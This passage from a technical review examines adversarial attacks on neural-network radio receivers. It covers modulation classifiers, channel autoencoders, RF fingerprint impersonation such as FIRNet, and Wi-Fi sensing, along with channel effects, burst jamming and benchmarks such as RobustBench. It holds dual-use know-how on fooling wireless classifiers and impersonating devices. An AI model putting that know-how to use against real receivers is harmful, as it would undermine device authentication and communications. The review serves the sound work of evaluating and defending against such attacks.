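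Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found on their protocol data that DeepFool's perturbations lost more of their effect than one-step perturbations when applied to a network of the same design trained with a different seed. Accuracy rose from 8.1% to 38.4% under DeepFool and from 12.8% to 19.7% under the one-step attack. A denoiser may therefore stop DeepFool just by changing the signal slightly.

The comparison with adversarial training may also be unequal. An adversarially trained classifier has no separate component for the attacker to leave out, so an ordinary white-box attack is already adapted to the defence. If the attack on the other system ignored the denoiser, the two defences faced attackers with different knowledge. The paper also reports its advantage in relative terms. Under PGD, an improvement of "at least 20.58%" is about 6 or 7 percentage points at the attack strength where the advantage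 is smallest. Under MIM, the smallest relative improvement is 4.09%, or about one percentage point, which is too close to the sampling error to be good evidence of an advantage.

The results support the claim that the denoiser removes a good part of the effect of several standard perturbations, though it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. It also takes much less time to train than adversarial training does. The results do not yet show that the defense is robust against an attacker who knows about the denoiser. To test that, a team would attack the denoiser and classifier as one network, using PGD, MIM and APGD with at least 100 steps and several restarts. This needs no special technique, because the denoiser is differentiable and the published procedure applies it once per window.

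### What to compare the damage with

Gaussian noise of equal power is the minimum control. The denoising paper does not report it, although its network learned to remove this kind of noise. The power is usually equal only on average. In the 2019 autoencoder's 14 dimensions, the energy of Gaussian noise varies from block to block with a standard deviation of 38% of its mean, while a universal perturbation has the same energy in every block. A fixed vector in a random direction is a useful second control because it separates the effect of adding a constant signal from the effect of choosing its direction well.

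Sadeghi and Larsson justified Gaussian jamming with a result from information theory. The result is that, for a given power, Gaussian interference does the most harm to a system that uses an ideal code with Gaussian signals. An autoencoder with sixteen messages and seven channel uses is far from that ideal, so a different jamming signal might do more harm.

Even a very simple jammer can be much stronger than steady Gaussian jamming. For BPSK with the Hamming (7,4) code at an E_b/N_0 of 14 dB, steady Gaussian jamming at a PSR of -6 dB gives a BLER of about 0.00006. If the jammer instead transmits at ten times the power during one block in ten and stays silent otherwise, the PSR in those blocks is +4 dB and roughly a third of them fail. The average BLER rises to about 0.03, some 500 times higher, with the same average power and no knowledge of the receiver.

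At the same E_b/N_0, the best black-box attack by Ho and colleagues reached a BLER of 0.014 against an autoencoder. If their experiment used the same code size and PSR, a jammer that transmits in bursts could probably cause a higher BLER. The comparison is fair if the budget limits average power over time, but not if it limits the power in every block, which rules out bursts. A paper that claims an advantage over jamming has to state which limit applies and, if it is the average, include burst jamming among its baselines.

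Showing that neural receivers are especially fragile also requires testing a classical receiver under an attack designed for it, an experiment missing from the 2019 letter. A team could find such an attack with Ho and colleagues' search. The search needs only a count of decoding errors, so it works on a decoder without gradients if the team leaves out the few starting candidates that the original version takes from gradients. With 100 candidates, 250 generations and 16 messages, one search takes about 400,000 decodings, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

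### What the attacker was given

An attack can look stronger than it is because the program gives the attacker information that nobody outside the receiver would have. The most common example is the true label. The script reads it from the dataset to compute the usual loss, which measures how badly the network predicts that label. A real attacker might have to use a substitute network's prediction instead. If the receiver already misclassifies a signal, a perturbation that moves the signal away from the predicted label may move it to the correct one. If the unattacked accuracy is 60% and the attack corrects a tenth of the errors this way, accuracy under attack is 4 points higher than with the true label.

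The assumption is more realistic for some tasks than for others. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* argues that an eavesdropper close to the transmitter could identify the modulation and then attack later symbols, because a transmitter usually keeps the same scheme for some time. For a channel autoencoder, the label is the message, which changes with every block, so a realistic attacker needs a universal perturbation.

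Computing the perturbation from the true label can also make a defence look stronger than it is. A network trained on such perturbations may learn to read the label from the perturbation instead of the signal, which image researchers call label leaking. RML2016.10a allows a simple test, because its windows at an SNR of -20 dB contain almost no information about their modulation. Guessing is right 9.1% of the time, so if an adversarially trained network does clearly better than that on attacked windows at this SNR, the information must have come from the perturbation.

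Knowing the exact received signal is a less obvious advantage for the attacker. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* states this assumption and justifies it with a military scenario in which the attacker is the transmitter. But a transmitter knows only what it sent, not the noise and fading that the receiver's window also contains. For an autoencoder, a team can measure how much this knowledge helps the attack by designing each perturbation with one draw of the noise and testing it with another. RML2016.10a contains only the noisy windows, so the team would have to generate new signals and save them before adding the noise.

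## Testing the result over a radio channel

In most of the tests so far, a program adds the perturbation to stored numbers, so the network receives exactly the sum the attacker designed. An attacker in the field would send the perturbation from a separate antenna. The perturbation would reach the receiver over its own path, with its own delay, strength and phase, and combine there with a signal the attacker did not know in advance.

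Researchers test attacks at three levels. In a stored-data test, a program adds the perturbation to the network's input, which may be a recording from a real radio. In a simulated-channel test, the program also applies a model of fading, noise or timing errors. In a radio test, one device transmits the attack and another records what arrives. The phrase "over the air" does not always mean that a test used radios. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, by Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, uses it for simulations in GNU Radio.

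In their baseline test on stored data, a one-step attack at a PSR of -10 dB pushed a variant of VT-CNN2 below the accuracy of guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same. That gap is far smaller than the 24 dB estimated for a flat boundary and a 128-sample window, though a one-step attack is not the best possible one. They also trained three copies of the network that differed only in window length. The 512-sample network was the most accurate under very weak perturbations, but above a PSR of -15 dB it was the least accurate and the 128-sample network was the most accurate. Longer windows therefore help the attacker, at least on this simulated dataset.

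### What the channel does to a perturbation

For a single sample, the receiver gets

y = h_t x + h_a p + n,

where *h_t* and *h_a* are complex numbers that describe the paths from the transmitter and from the attacker. Multiplying by a complex number changes a signal's strength and rotates its phase.

Suppose the attacker designs *p* to push the input straight at a flat decision boundary, and the path rotates all of *p* by an angle θ relative to the signal. The component of *p* toward the boundary is then multiplied by cos θ. At 60 degrees, the attacker needs 6 dB more power for the same effect. At 90 degrees, *p* no longer moves the input toward the boundary, and at larger angles it moves the input away. If every angle is equally likely, a perturbation of twice the length needed without rotation crosses the boundary one time in three.

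The angle also drifts if the attacker's oscillator differs in frequency from the transmitter's. A difference of 0.1% of the sampling rate changes it by 46 degrees over 128 samples. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley tested a milder case, an error in the receiver's own tuning, which rotates the signal and the perturbation together. Their classifier had learned to tolerate errors of up to 1% of the sampling rate, but an error of 0.1% still raised its accuracy on attacked signals by about 10%.

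Timing errors had a larger effect. At a PSR of -12 dB, starting the classifier's window four samples (half a symbol) late raised accuracy by 20%. Shifts of more than one symbol weakened the attack only slightly more.

Fresh noise also sometimes undid the attack. For one BPSK signal at a PSR of -10 dB, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough to make the correct label's score the highest again on average. It did not restore the correct label for the individual QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM signals examined.

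Receivers also filter out frequencies outside the wanted signal's band. The test signals of Flowers, Buehrer and Headley have eight samples per symbol and a roll-off factor (the extra bandwidth from smoothing the pulses) of 0.35, so they fill 1.35/8, or 17%, of the sampled bandwidth. If a perturbation's power is spread evenly over the sampled bandwidth, a filter that passes only the signal's band weakens it by 7.7 dB. The simulation includes a filter in the intended receiver, but the paper describes none in front of the classifier. A classifier behind such a filter might withstand the same attack better. The paper also lists amplifier distortion and the limited precision of the receiver's converter as obstacles, but doesn't test them.

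Automatic gain control, which keeps the receiver's output at a steady level, scales the signal and the perturbation equally, so it leaves the PSR unchanged. But if the gain differs between two recordings, their power levels are not comparable.

### A transmitter that disguises its own signal

In the simulations by Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, the attacker is the transmitter itself, which adds a perturbation to its own signal so that an eavesdropper cannot identify the modulation. The signal and the perturbation travel over the same path, so fading cannot rotate one relative to the other. The paper leaves attacks from a separate device to future work, so its results provide no evidence about an outside attacker.

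This kind of attacker also has to keep the message readable for the intended receiver. The paper therefore measures the bit error rate alongside the classifier's accuracy, with 10,000 trials at each SNR.

For BPSK, a PSR of -4 dB reduced the classifier's accuracy to about zero with no noticeable increase in bit errors, but only when the SNR was above 15 dB. At a PSR of -8 dB, an eavesdropper with an SNR of 10 dB still identified the modulation 20% of the time, and the transmitter needed about 2 dB more power to keep its original bit error rate. For QPSK, reducing the classifier's accuracy below 20% required about 4 dB more power.

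For 16-QAM, whose constellation points lie closer together, a PSR of -4 dB caused errors in about 16% of bits even without noise. Attacks this strong often harmed the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

None of these perturbations is weak by Sadeghi and Larsson's standard. At an SNR of 15 dB, a PSR of -4 dB corresponds to a PNR of 11 dB. The intended receiver tolerates such a strong perturbation partly because its filter removes some of it and partly because BPSK has only two, widely separated points.

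### Fading between a separate attacker and the receiver

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, by Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, simulates an outside attacker targeting VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a, at an SNR of 10 dB in most tests. The attacker's path includes Rayleigh fading (random variation in strength caused by many overlapping reflections), loss with distance, and shadowing by obstacles. The perturbation arrives perfectly in sync with the signal.

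Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 attack, which ignores the channel, did almost no damage at low PNR. An attacker who knows the channel can do better, and favouring the samples it passes most strongly works better than reversing its effects. Suppose the attacker wants to move two samples equally, the channel passes the first at full strength and the second at a tenth, and the energy budget is 2. Reversing the channel means sending about 0.14 and 1.41, so both arrive at 0.14. Favouring the stronger sample means sending 1.41 and 0.14, which arrive as 1.41 and 0.014, a total about five times as large. Kim and colleagues likewise found that maximising the received power worked better than reversing the channel.

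Knowing the channel mattered more to the attacker than knowing the input. When the attacker knew the exact channel, a universal perturbation built from 40 collected inputs was more effective than attacks that used the exact input but only the channel's statistical distribution. A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel, although the attacker could fool both by designing the perturbation for the two channels jointly.

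The paper gives each of the 128 samples its own fading coefficient but does not state whether the coefficients within a window are related, and the size of these effects depends on this. If the coefficients' phases are independent, fading rotates each sample of the perturbation by an unrelated angle. For a perturbation with equal power in every sample, the push towards a flat boundary then averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(2 × 128), or one sixteenth, of the perturbation's length. A perturbation twice as long as necessary would almost never cross the boundary, but it would cross one time in three if fading rotated every sample by the same random angle.

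For short windows, rotating all samples by the same angle is more realistic. In *Hacking the Waveform*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) sampled Wi-Fi signals 20 million times a second. At that rate, 128 samples last 6.4 microseconds, during which a walking person moves about a hundredth of a millimetre. Reflections with different delays can still distort the perturbation, but they act as a filter that stays nearly constant over the window, and the researchers model them that way.

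Anyone reproducing the channel-aware attacks would also need the code to determine whether the coefficients are complex. The paper mentions phase changes, but a Rayleigh distribution describes only magnitudes. If the program multiplied each sample by a positive number, the perturbation would mostly keep its direction, and the 2018 attack would have failed mainly because of lost power.

The amount of lost power is also unclear. The attacker is at ten times the reference distance, with a path-loss exponent of 2.7. Engineers usually apply this exponent to power, which gives a loss of 27 dB. The paper's formula applies it to amplitude, which gives 54 dB. The paper does not state whether its PNR refers to power before or after this loss.

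In other simulations, attacks remained fairly effective after passing through the channel. Restuccia and colleagues attacked a classifier for the 24 schemes of RadioML 2018.01A with a repeating jamming signal and full knowledge of the network. The attack cut accuracy from 60% to about a third of that without fading, and to about half with fading at high SNR. Their gradient formula includes the attacker's path, so this attack is also designed for the channel.

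In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021), Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues modelled a much simpler channel for the attacker, which rotates the whole perturbation by one random phase and includes no fading, path loss or timing error. They trained a network to produce many universal perturbations that still work after such a rotation.

These varied perturbations had no advantage over a single fixed one against an undefended modulation classifier, but they did much better than the fixed one when the receiver tried to remove the attack. A receiver can transmit known pilot signals, subtract them from what arrives, and average the remainders to estimate the perturbation. Subtracting this estimate restored accuracy under the fixed perturbation to 67%, close to the 69% without an attack. Against the varied perturbations, a defender who trained a generator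 of the same design and subtracted its output had an accuracy of 23%.

They also trained the generator to make its perturbations resemble Gaussian noise. For an attack on the (7,4) autoencoder at a PSR of -6 dB, this lowered a detector's F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) from nearly 1 to 0.61, while the attack remained almost as damaging. Lowering the score further to 0.53, close to guessing, made the attack much weaker.

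The pilot test result is hard to reconcile with a random phase. If every perturbation arrives with a new, uniformly random phase, an average over 10,000 pilots shrinks to about 1% of a perturbation's length, and subtracting it changes almost nothing. Yet subtracting the average weakened the attack on the autoencoder until Bahramali and colleagues forced the generated perturbations to differ more from one another. The test may have omitted the phase rotation or used the same phase throughout. Checking the code could settle this, and the answer affects how easily a real receiver could cancel a fixed perturbation.

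In the published version of their paper, Bahramali and colleagues cite a shorter workshop paper by Restuccia's group and call its attack impractical because it requires knowing a series of consecutive inputs. In *Hacking the Waveform*, Restuccia and colleagues compute the attack on one set of signals and test it on another, which partly answers this objection.

### Radio experiments and device fingerprints

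The radio experiments in *Hacking the Waveform* use a different task, radio fingerprinting, in which a network identifies a transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. Five software radios of the same model, the USRP N210, sent identical Wi-Fi signals in an office with 64 antennas on the ceiling. The network identified the right device 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Restuccia and colleagues then used five other transmitters to impersonate the first five. When the impersonating transmitters sent their own signals, the network classified them as the intended devices 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. When they replayed recordings of the genuine devices, the rate rose only to 30%. The paper attributes this low rate to the channel. But a replayed signal also picks up imperfections from the radios that record and resend it, and the network had learned to recognise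 devices by such imperfections. Repeating the replay over a cable, which removes the radio channel, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Their own method, FIRNet, raised the rate to as much as 97%. It passes the impostor's signal through a short filter and adjusts the filter until the network names the chosen device. The filter's limit made a large difference:

- With coefficients of at most 0.1, the network assigned every signal to the same device.
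- With a limit of 1, the success rate was 79%.
- With a limit of 10 and a filter of 20 coefficients, it was 97%.

The last limit hardly constrained the filter, whose average coefficients stayed below 1. FIRNet shapes the attacker's own transmission rather than adding a weak signal to somebody else's, so the 97% has no corresponding PSR and is not comparable with the results on modulation classifiers.

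The attacker has no access to the network's weights, but the training formula uses the probability the network assigns to the chosen device. An outsider would probably learn much less, perhaps only whether the receiver acknowledged a packet. The paper suggests using acknowledgements instead of the probability but does not report a test with them. It also does not explain how the program computes the gradient for the filter without access to the target network.

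A second team would have to determine how the filter interacts with the receiver's equaliser, which estimates the channel from known parts of each packet and reverses its effect. If the attacker filters the whole packet, the equaliser should treat the filter as part of the channel and remove most of its effect. The success of FIRNet suggests that the filter left the known parts unchanged or that the equaliser was imperfect, but the paper does not discuss this.

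In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a USRP N210 to record signals from ten commercial LoRa transmitters, which are low-power radios for connected devices. They added the perturbations digitally at the network's input, as a deliberate worst case, instead of transmitting them. This is a stored-data test on the three-level scale.

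When the attacker had full knowledge of a convolutional network, a one-step attack made the network misidentify 87.2% of packets, and the iterated PGD attack 96.2%. A universal perturbation reached 81.7% when Ma and colleagues combined several practical difficulties: the attack was designed using other devices and another network, there was a gap in time, and the attack had to work in real time.

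If the ten devices are equally common, giving every packet the same label makes 90% of the labels wrong, so the 81.7% success rate is close to that limit. The success rate also includes packets that the network would have misidentified anyway.

The result could change over a real radio channel, where the signal and the perturbation would combine before the receiver synchronises, normalises and transforms the packet for classification. Ma and colleagues process the two separately and then add them, which generally produces a different input to the classifier. Normalisation, for example, divides by the energy of everything in the window, which over the air would include the perturbation.

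### How far channel assumptions explain the differences

| Study | Level | Attacker's path | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, Buehrer and Headley | Simulated channel | Same as the signal's; noise, tuning and timing errors | Attack works at high SNR; a four-sample shift raises accuracy by 20% at a PSR of -12 dB |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulated channel | Separate; fading, path loss and shadowing, perfect timing | Attack that ignores the channel does almost nothing at low PNR; attacks designed for it work |
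| Bahramali and colleagues | Simulated channel | Separate; one random phase | Universal perturbations work, and varied ones resist subtraction |
| Restuccia and colleagues, jamming | Simulated channel | Separate; fading and noise | Accuracy falls from 60% to about half of that at high SNR |
| Restuccia and colleagues, fingerprinting | Real radios | Impostor's own transmission | 30% success with replay, up to 97% with FIRNet |
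| Ma and colleagues | Stored data from real radios | None | 81.7% of packets misidentified |

Across the simulations, a perturbation designed for one exact input loses strength when the channel changes it. The attacker can regain much of the lost effect by including the channel in the design.

The results appear to conflict over whether an attacker has to know the channel. This knowledge was essential in the tests with separate fading, but not for the transmitter that disguised itself or for the perturbations with a random phase. The assumptions explain most of the difference. The disguised transmitter has no separate path. With a random phase, only one angle is unknown, and the attacker can prepare for it by training on many angles. If each sample had its own unknown phase, this training would hardly help, because no direction would come through the channel better than another.

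When two channel studies disagree, the first thing to check is therefore how quickly the phase varies within a window. A team could run the same perturbation through both fading models at equal received power. If the attack that ignores the channel still fails under a common phase rotation, phase variation doesn't explain the disagreement, and the cause is something else, such as path loss.

The fingerprinting results give no basis for choosing between the fading models because they come from a different task and a different kind of attack. None of these studies tests the same perturbation at all three levels, which would most directly measure how much damage the channel prevents.

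### What a channel experiment has to release

A team that simulates a channel should publish the simulation code and the coefficients it drew, because the formula alone is not enough to reproduce the channel, as the uncertainty over phase and path loss shows. The coefficients for 5,500 windows of 128 samples take up about 5.6 megabytes at single precision. With the coefficients, a second team can compare its results window by window, as it could with published noise for an autoencoder.

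A radio experiment needs recordings in four conditions at the same fixed gain: both transmitters off, only the legitimate one on, only the attacker's on, and both on. Suppose the average power in the first three is 0.1, 10.1 and 1.1. Subtracting the noise leaves a signal power of 10 and a perturbation power of 1, so the SNR is 20 dB, the PSR -10 dB and the PNR 10 dB, measured at the receiver. Without the attacker-only recording, readers would have to trust the stated PSR.

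The recordings should contain the IQ samples as they left the receiver, before equalisation or normalisation. At 20 million samples a second and four bytes per sample, ten seconds of recording take up 800 megabytes, so a team may have to publish only selected stretches and state how it chose them.

| Also release | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Radio models, antennas, filters and sampling rate | Each changes the perturbation before it reaches the network |
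| Transmit and receive gains, and whether they stayed fixed | Needed to compare the power in different recordings |
| Positions, distances and carrier frequency | Determine path loss and reflections |
| How the devices shared time and frequency references | A common clock removes errors that a real attacker would face |
| Known symbols and true labels | Allow others to measure bit errors and accuracy |
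| Date and length of every session, and what moved between sessions | Show how many different channels the result covers |

The number of sessions can matter more than the number of windows, because windows from one session share the same positions and much of the same channel. If the results of windows from one session have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 windows are worth only

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

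independent ones. Ten short sessions with the devices in different places would give a much better estimate than one long session. *Hacking the Waveform* does not give distances, gains, the number of sessions or the number of test signals for its radio results, so the uncertainty of the 97% is unknown.

With good recordings, a second team can recompute the power ratios, rerun the original network and try a different one on the same received signals. It can also check whether a filter or a denoiser would have stopped this attack. Because the recorded signals are fixed, the team cannot test an attacker who adapts to that defence.

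If the team has both the attacker-only recording and the transmitted perturbation, it can partly work around this by estimating the channel from them and applying the estimate to a new perturbation in software. The channel is still simulated, but a simulation based on measurements is more convincing than one based on an invented channel. The test still leaves out any channel effects the estimate missed.

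A retrained channel autoencoder needs new transmissions because its encoder sends different signals. An attack like FIRNet also needs them if it learns from the receiver's responses, since each response depends on what the attacker sent before. A team also has to set up the radios again to find out whether the result holds in another room, on another day or with other hardware.

Restuccia and colleagues released their training code and promised to share the testbed recordings and trained models once a journal accepted the paper. Contracts prevented them from releasing their larger fingerprinting datasets, which cover 500 Wi-Fi devices and 500 aircraft transmitters. Another team can therefore test the method on its own devices but cannot check the accuracies published for those datasets. The fixed ceiling antennas would help a team with access to the same office repeat the geometry, if it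 knew which antennas the original experiment used.

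## Benchmarks, reporting and artefact review

Rerunning an attack, even carefully, only shows how one team's networks perform under that team's settings. The result is hard to compare with another paper's, because the two papers usually differ in their test windows, SNR levels, power budgets, search methods and ways of counting errors. A robustness benchmark fixes these choices and leaves participants only the design and training of the network. It can't show whether its data and power budget resemble the conditions in which the network will be used.

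### RobustBench, a precedent from image recognition

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. It uses three standard labelled image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the two CIFAR datasets, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range or, on a separate list, add a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5. On ImageNet, the limit per colour value is 4/255. The attacker knows the whole network, and the maintainers run AutoAttack on every entry instead of relying on the submitted figures.

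Each entry lists the accuracy without an attack, the accuracy under AutoAttack and, if another attack reduced accuracy further, that lower figure. An early leader had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in its original evaluation, which included an additional attack. The list also marks networks trained on extra data, since extra data raises accuracy both with and without an attack.

Several earlier projects had flaws. RobustML collected claims about defences and outside attempts to break them, but it ran no attacks itself, and too few people submitted attempts. Critics of another benchmark, DEEPSEC, objected that it averaged accuracy over attacks. If three attacks leave accuracies of 20%, 60% and 70%, the average is 50%, but an attacker would use the first, which leaves 20%.

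RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients with respect to their input, use randomness when they classify, or run an optimisation loop for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard attack tests them reliably. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and plan to lift them if a reliable standard test appears.

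These rules would exclude some radio defences, such as randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. They are also hard to apply to ordinary receivers, because a receiver's converter rounds every voltage to one of a fixed number of levels, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A radio benchmark would have to add the perturbation after the converter or specify a smooth approximation of the rounding.

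Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 defended models on four of the leaderboard's lists, with the newest CIFAR-10 entries dating from 2024. He points out that RobustBench doesn't show how accurate each network would be without its defence. He therefore looked up the published accuracy of an undefended network with the same or a similar architecture:

| List | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to an undefended network |
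|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | -7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | -3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | -17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | -8.5 points |

The size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table. Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the undefended baseline for 94 models, and the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points when only exact matches are included. He also didn't train the undefended networks himself, so differences in training data and procedure affect the gap. A wrong baseline for one small network made a defended model look 21 points better than its undefended counterpart until Bunzel corrected the value.

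Training both versions in the same way, as *SafeAMC* did for modulation classifiers, avoids most of these problems.

### What a radio benchmark would have to fix

Of the radio releases that a team checking the 2018 and 2019 papers would try first, the rfml library is the closest to a benchmark. But its README lists no trained networks to compare, and each team can choose its own settings, whereas a benchmark should fix them.

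RobustBench's budget rule would not work well for radio signals. Croce and colleagues rely on limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same, but for a radio signal that size depends on the modulation scheme. If a receiver decodes one symbol at a time and signals have unit power, a perturbation can reach the boundary to a neighbouring symbol at a PSR of 0 dB for BPSK, -3 dB for QPSK, -10 dB for 16-QAM and about -16 dB for 64-QAM. Above these values, even an ideal symbol-by-symbol receiver makes errors. A single PSR limit for all schemes would therefore be harmless for some and impossible to withstand for others.

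For a modulation classifier, the perturbation can be larger before the correct label changes, because a wrong symbol doesn't necessarily change the scheme. But *SafeAMC* observes that a perturbation at -20 dB can turn 16-QAM into something like 64-QAM, which suggests that even perturbations this small are close to the limit. A benchmark could run an ideal classifier, which knows the signal model, on the attacked signals and count only the windows it still classifies correctly.

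A benchmark should also publish accuracy at each SNR as part of its score, under both a fixed PSR and a fixed PNR, because a defence may do well under one and badly under the other.

For channel autoencoders, each entry would be an encoder-decoder pair. The benchmark would fix the number of messages, the number of channel uses, the energy limit and the noise formula. The maintainers would design a new perturbation for every entry, because each has its own constellation. They could also keep a conventional code with its best decoder as a permanent entry and attack it with a gradient-free search.

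### A Wi-Fi sensing evaluation

Researchers have tried to build a benchmark of this kind for Wi-Fi sensing. A Wi-Fi receiver continually estimates how the channel changes the strength and phase of each of the signal's carrier frequencies, or subcarriers. These estimates are called channel state information (CSI). People moving in a room alter how the signal reflects, so a neural network can learn to recognise from the CSI what someone is doing or who is walking past.

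One evaluation of Wi-Fi sensing networks, from November 2025, covered six networks and three datasets in its first version. A 2026 revision covers five architectures and four datasets. Both versions include attacks with full knowledge of the network, attacks transferred from another network and universal perturbations. The evaluation builds on SenseFi, an earlier public collection of such networks, and its own implementations largely matched SenseFi's published results.

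The datasets in the first version are small:

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training examples | Test examples | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR | Activity | 7 | 3,977 | 996 | 1.6 points |
| NTU-HAR | Activity | 6 | 936 | 264 | 3.1 points |
| NTU-HID | Identity, from gait | 14 | 546 | 294 | 2.9 points |

The text gives a split of 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, but the listed test shares of the two NTU datasets are 22% and 35%. A second team would therefore need the list of examples in each split. If the test share were 10%, only 120 of NTU-HAR's 1,200 examples would be used for testing, and the standard error would be 4.6 points. The evaluation repeats every set-up with five seeds but keeps the split fixed, so averaging over the seeds doesn't reduce this error.

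The attacker in this evaluation has broken into the device that runs the network and changes the CSI just before classification, so this is a stored-data test. The budgets are signal-to-perturbation ratios of 10, 20 and 40 dB, equivalent to PSRs of -10, -20 and -40 dB. They appear in one passage as "10–40 dB PSR", and a team that took 20 dB PSR literally would use a perturbation with a hundred times the signal's power.

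The program also standardises each subcarrier's values before the attack, which changes what a PSR means. Suppose a subcarrier's amplitude averages 10 and varies with a standard deviation of 1. Standardising subtracts the mean, so a PSR of -20 dB allows a typical change of 0.1, about 40 dB below the original amplitude. The evaluation's PSRs are therefore not comparable with those in attacks on IQ samples.

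### Its physical constraints

An attack on stored CSI can produce changes that no movement in a room would cause. To rule these out, the first version of the evaluation reshapes the perturbation after every step of the attack:

1. It blends the values of nearby subcarriers, because reflections affect similar frequencies in similar ways.
2. It smooths the perturbation over time, since the channel changes slowly from one packet to the next.
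3. It mixes the values across antennas to match the correlations in clean data.
4. It penalises a batch of attacked examples for looking statistically different from a clean batch.
5. It rescales the perturbation to the permitted length.

In the first version, this almost stopped the PGD attack, cutting mean success from 57.4% to 0.2% on UT-HAR and from 47.6% to 0.2% on NTU-HAR. In the 2026 revision, mean white-box success on activity recognition fell from 75.4% to 19.3% on one dataset and from 53.5% to 27.1% on the other. These drops are still large, but an attack that succeeds a fifth or a quarter of the time is a real threat, unlike one that succeeds on 0.2% of inputs.

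Repeated smoothing may explain part of the first version's result. Applying a Gaussian filter of width σ *k* times is equivalent to applying one of width σ√*k* once. Over 100 steps, the filter acts on the first step's contribution 100 times, as if it were ten times as wide as intended. The attack may therefore have searched much smoother perturbations than the physics requires. A fairer search would optimise an unrestricted signal *u*, pass it through the filter once to get *p = Cu*, and compute the gradient through the filter. If that attack also failed, the constraint itself would be the likely reason.

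The constraints also describe natural changes in a channel, not what an attacker can do. An attacker who controls the device can write any values into the CSI, and needs realistic ones only to avoid detection. An attacker using an external transmitter faces different limits, such as timing and the path to the receiver. The evaluation supports the claim that unconstrained attacks on stored CSI exaggerate what is possible over the air, but it includes no radio test to measure by how much.

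### Averages that hide the comparison

The first version reports its PGD results as 57.4 ± 41.7% on UT-HAR and 47.6 ± 41.1% on NTU-HAR, and as 0.2 ± 0.4% and 0.2 ± 0.3% with the constraints. The ± values are standard deviations across power budgets, networks and attack settings, so they mostly reflect differences between these conditions. If an attack succeeded on exactly 100%, 70% and 2% of inputs at the three budgets, every time and on every network, the mean would be 57% and the standard deviation 41 points.

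The averages by budget have a similar problem. At a PSR of -10 dB, mean success on UT-HAR was 62.3%, but this seems to be an average over DeepFool, PGD and the constrained PGD, weighted about equally. Since the constrained attack hardly ever succeeded, the other two must have succeeded on roughly 93% of inputs. The 93% figure is the relevant measure of how fragile these networks are.

According to the revision, activity recognition is highly vulnerable and identification resists attack. However, its experiments used untargeted attacks, which succeed if they cause any wrong label, on the activity networks and targeted attacks, which are harder, on the identification networks. The first version ran both kinds on all three datasets. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 67.1% and 61.3% of inputs in the two activity datasets and 57.4% in the identification dataset, while targeted attacks succeeded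 on 57.4% and 47.6% for activity and 33.8% for identification. Much of the apparent resistance of identification may therefore be due to the use of targeted attacks.

The two versions also conflict on how network size affects robustness. In the first, three small networks were less robust than three large ones on every dataset. In the revision, simple architectures were more robust than large ones. Both findings may be correct, because the sets of networks differ. The three small networks also used the same kind of encoder, trained in the same way, so they were closer to three variants of one design than to three independent examples.

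The shared encoder probably explains the transfer results as well. At a PSR of -20 dB, untargeted perturbations designed for one small network succeeded on another 57.1% of the time. The rate was 2.2% among the large networks, and between small and large ones it was 0.6% in one direction and 2.5% in the other. By contrast, *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition* (2025) reports black-box success of 95.6%, close to its 97.0% for white-box attacks. It used different datasets and its own power limit, which it describes as undetectable. These rates vary too much across networks and studies for a single "Wi-Fi sensing" transfer rate to be meaningful.

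The first version reports a mean success of 48.3% for universal perturbations at a PSR of -10 dB. Averaging the updates over each batch of inputs reduced it to 31.7%, preserving the channel correlations reduced it to 22.4%, and doing both reduced it to 0.8%. No physical constraint forces an attacker to average, although the evaluation treats averaging as added realism. If a perturbation found without averaging preserves the same correlations and does more damage, an attacker will use it, so 22.4% is a better estimate of the threat than 0.8%.

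The evaluation says in one passage that its code will be released upon acceptance, but its conclusion says that the code is released. Without the code, a second team cannot repeat the constrained attack exactly, because the text gives the filter formulas but not the delay spread or smoothing width they require.

### Ways a benchmark can mislead

If everyone knows the attack in advance, people can tune a defence until that attack fails. RobustBench automatically flags cases where AutoAttack's result may be unreliable, and it invites outsiders to complement AutoAttack with attacks adapted to the defence. This works well if people make the effort, but judging by RobustML, few people volunteer. The maintainers of a radio benchmark could require designers to submit their own best attack on each defence they enter.

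Croce and colleagues note that researchers kept testing new attacks on the same two defended networks, so some of the attacks may be too specialised to those networks. Their collection of more than 80 downloadable models makes this less likely.

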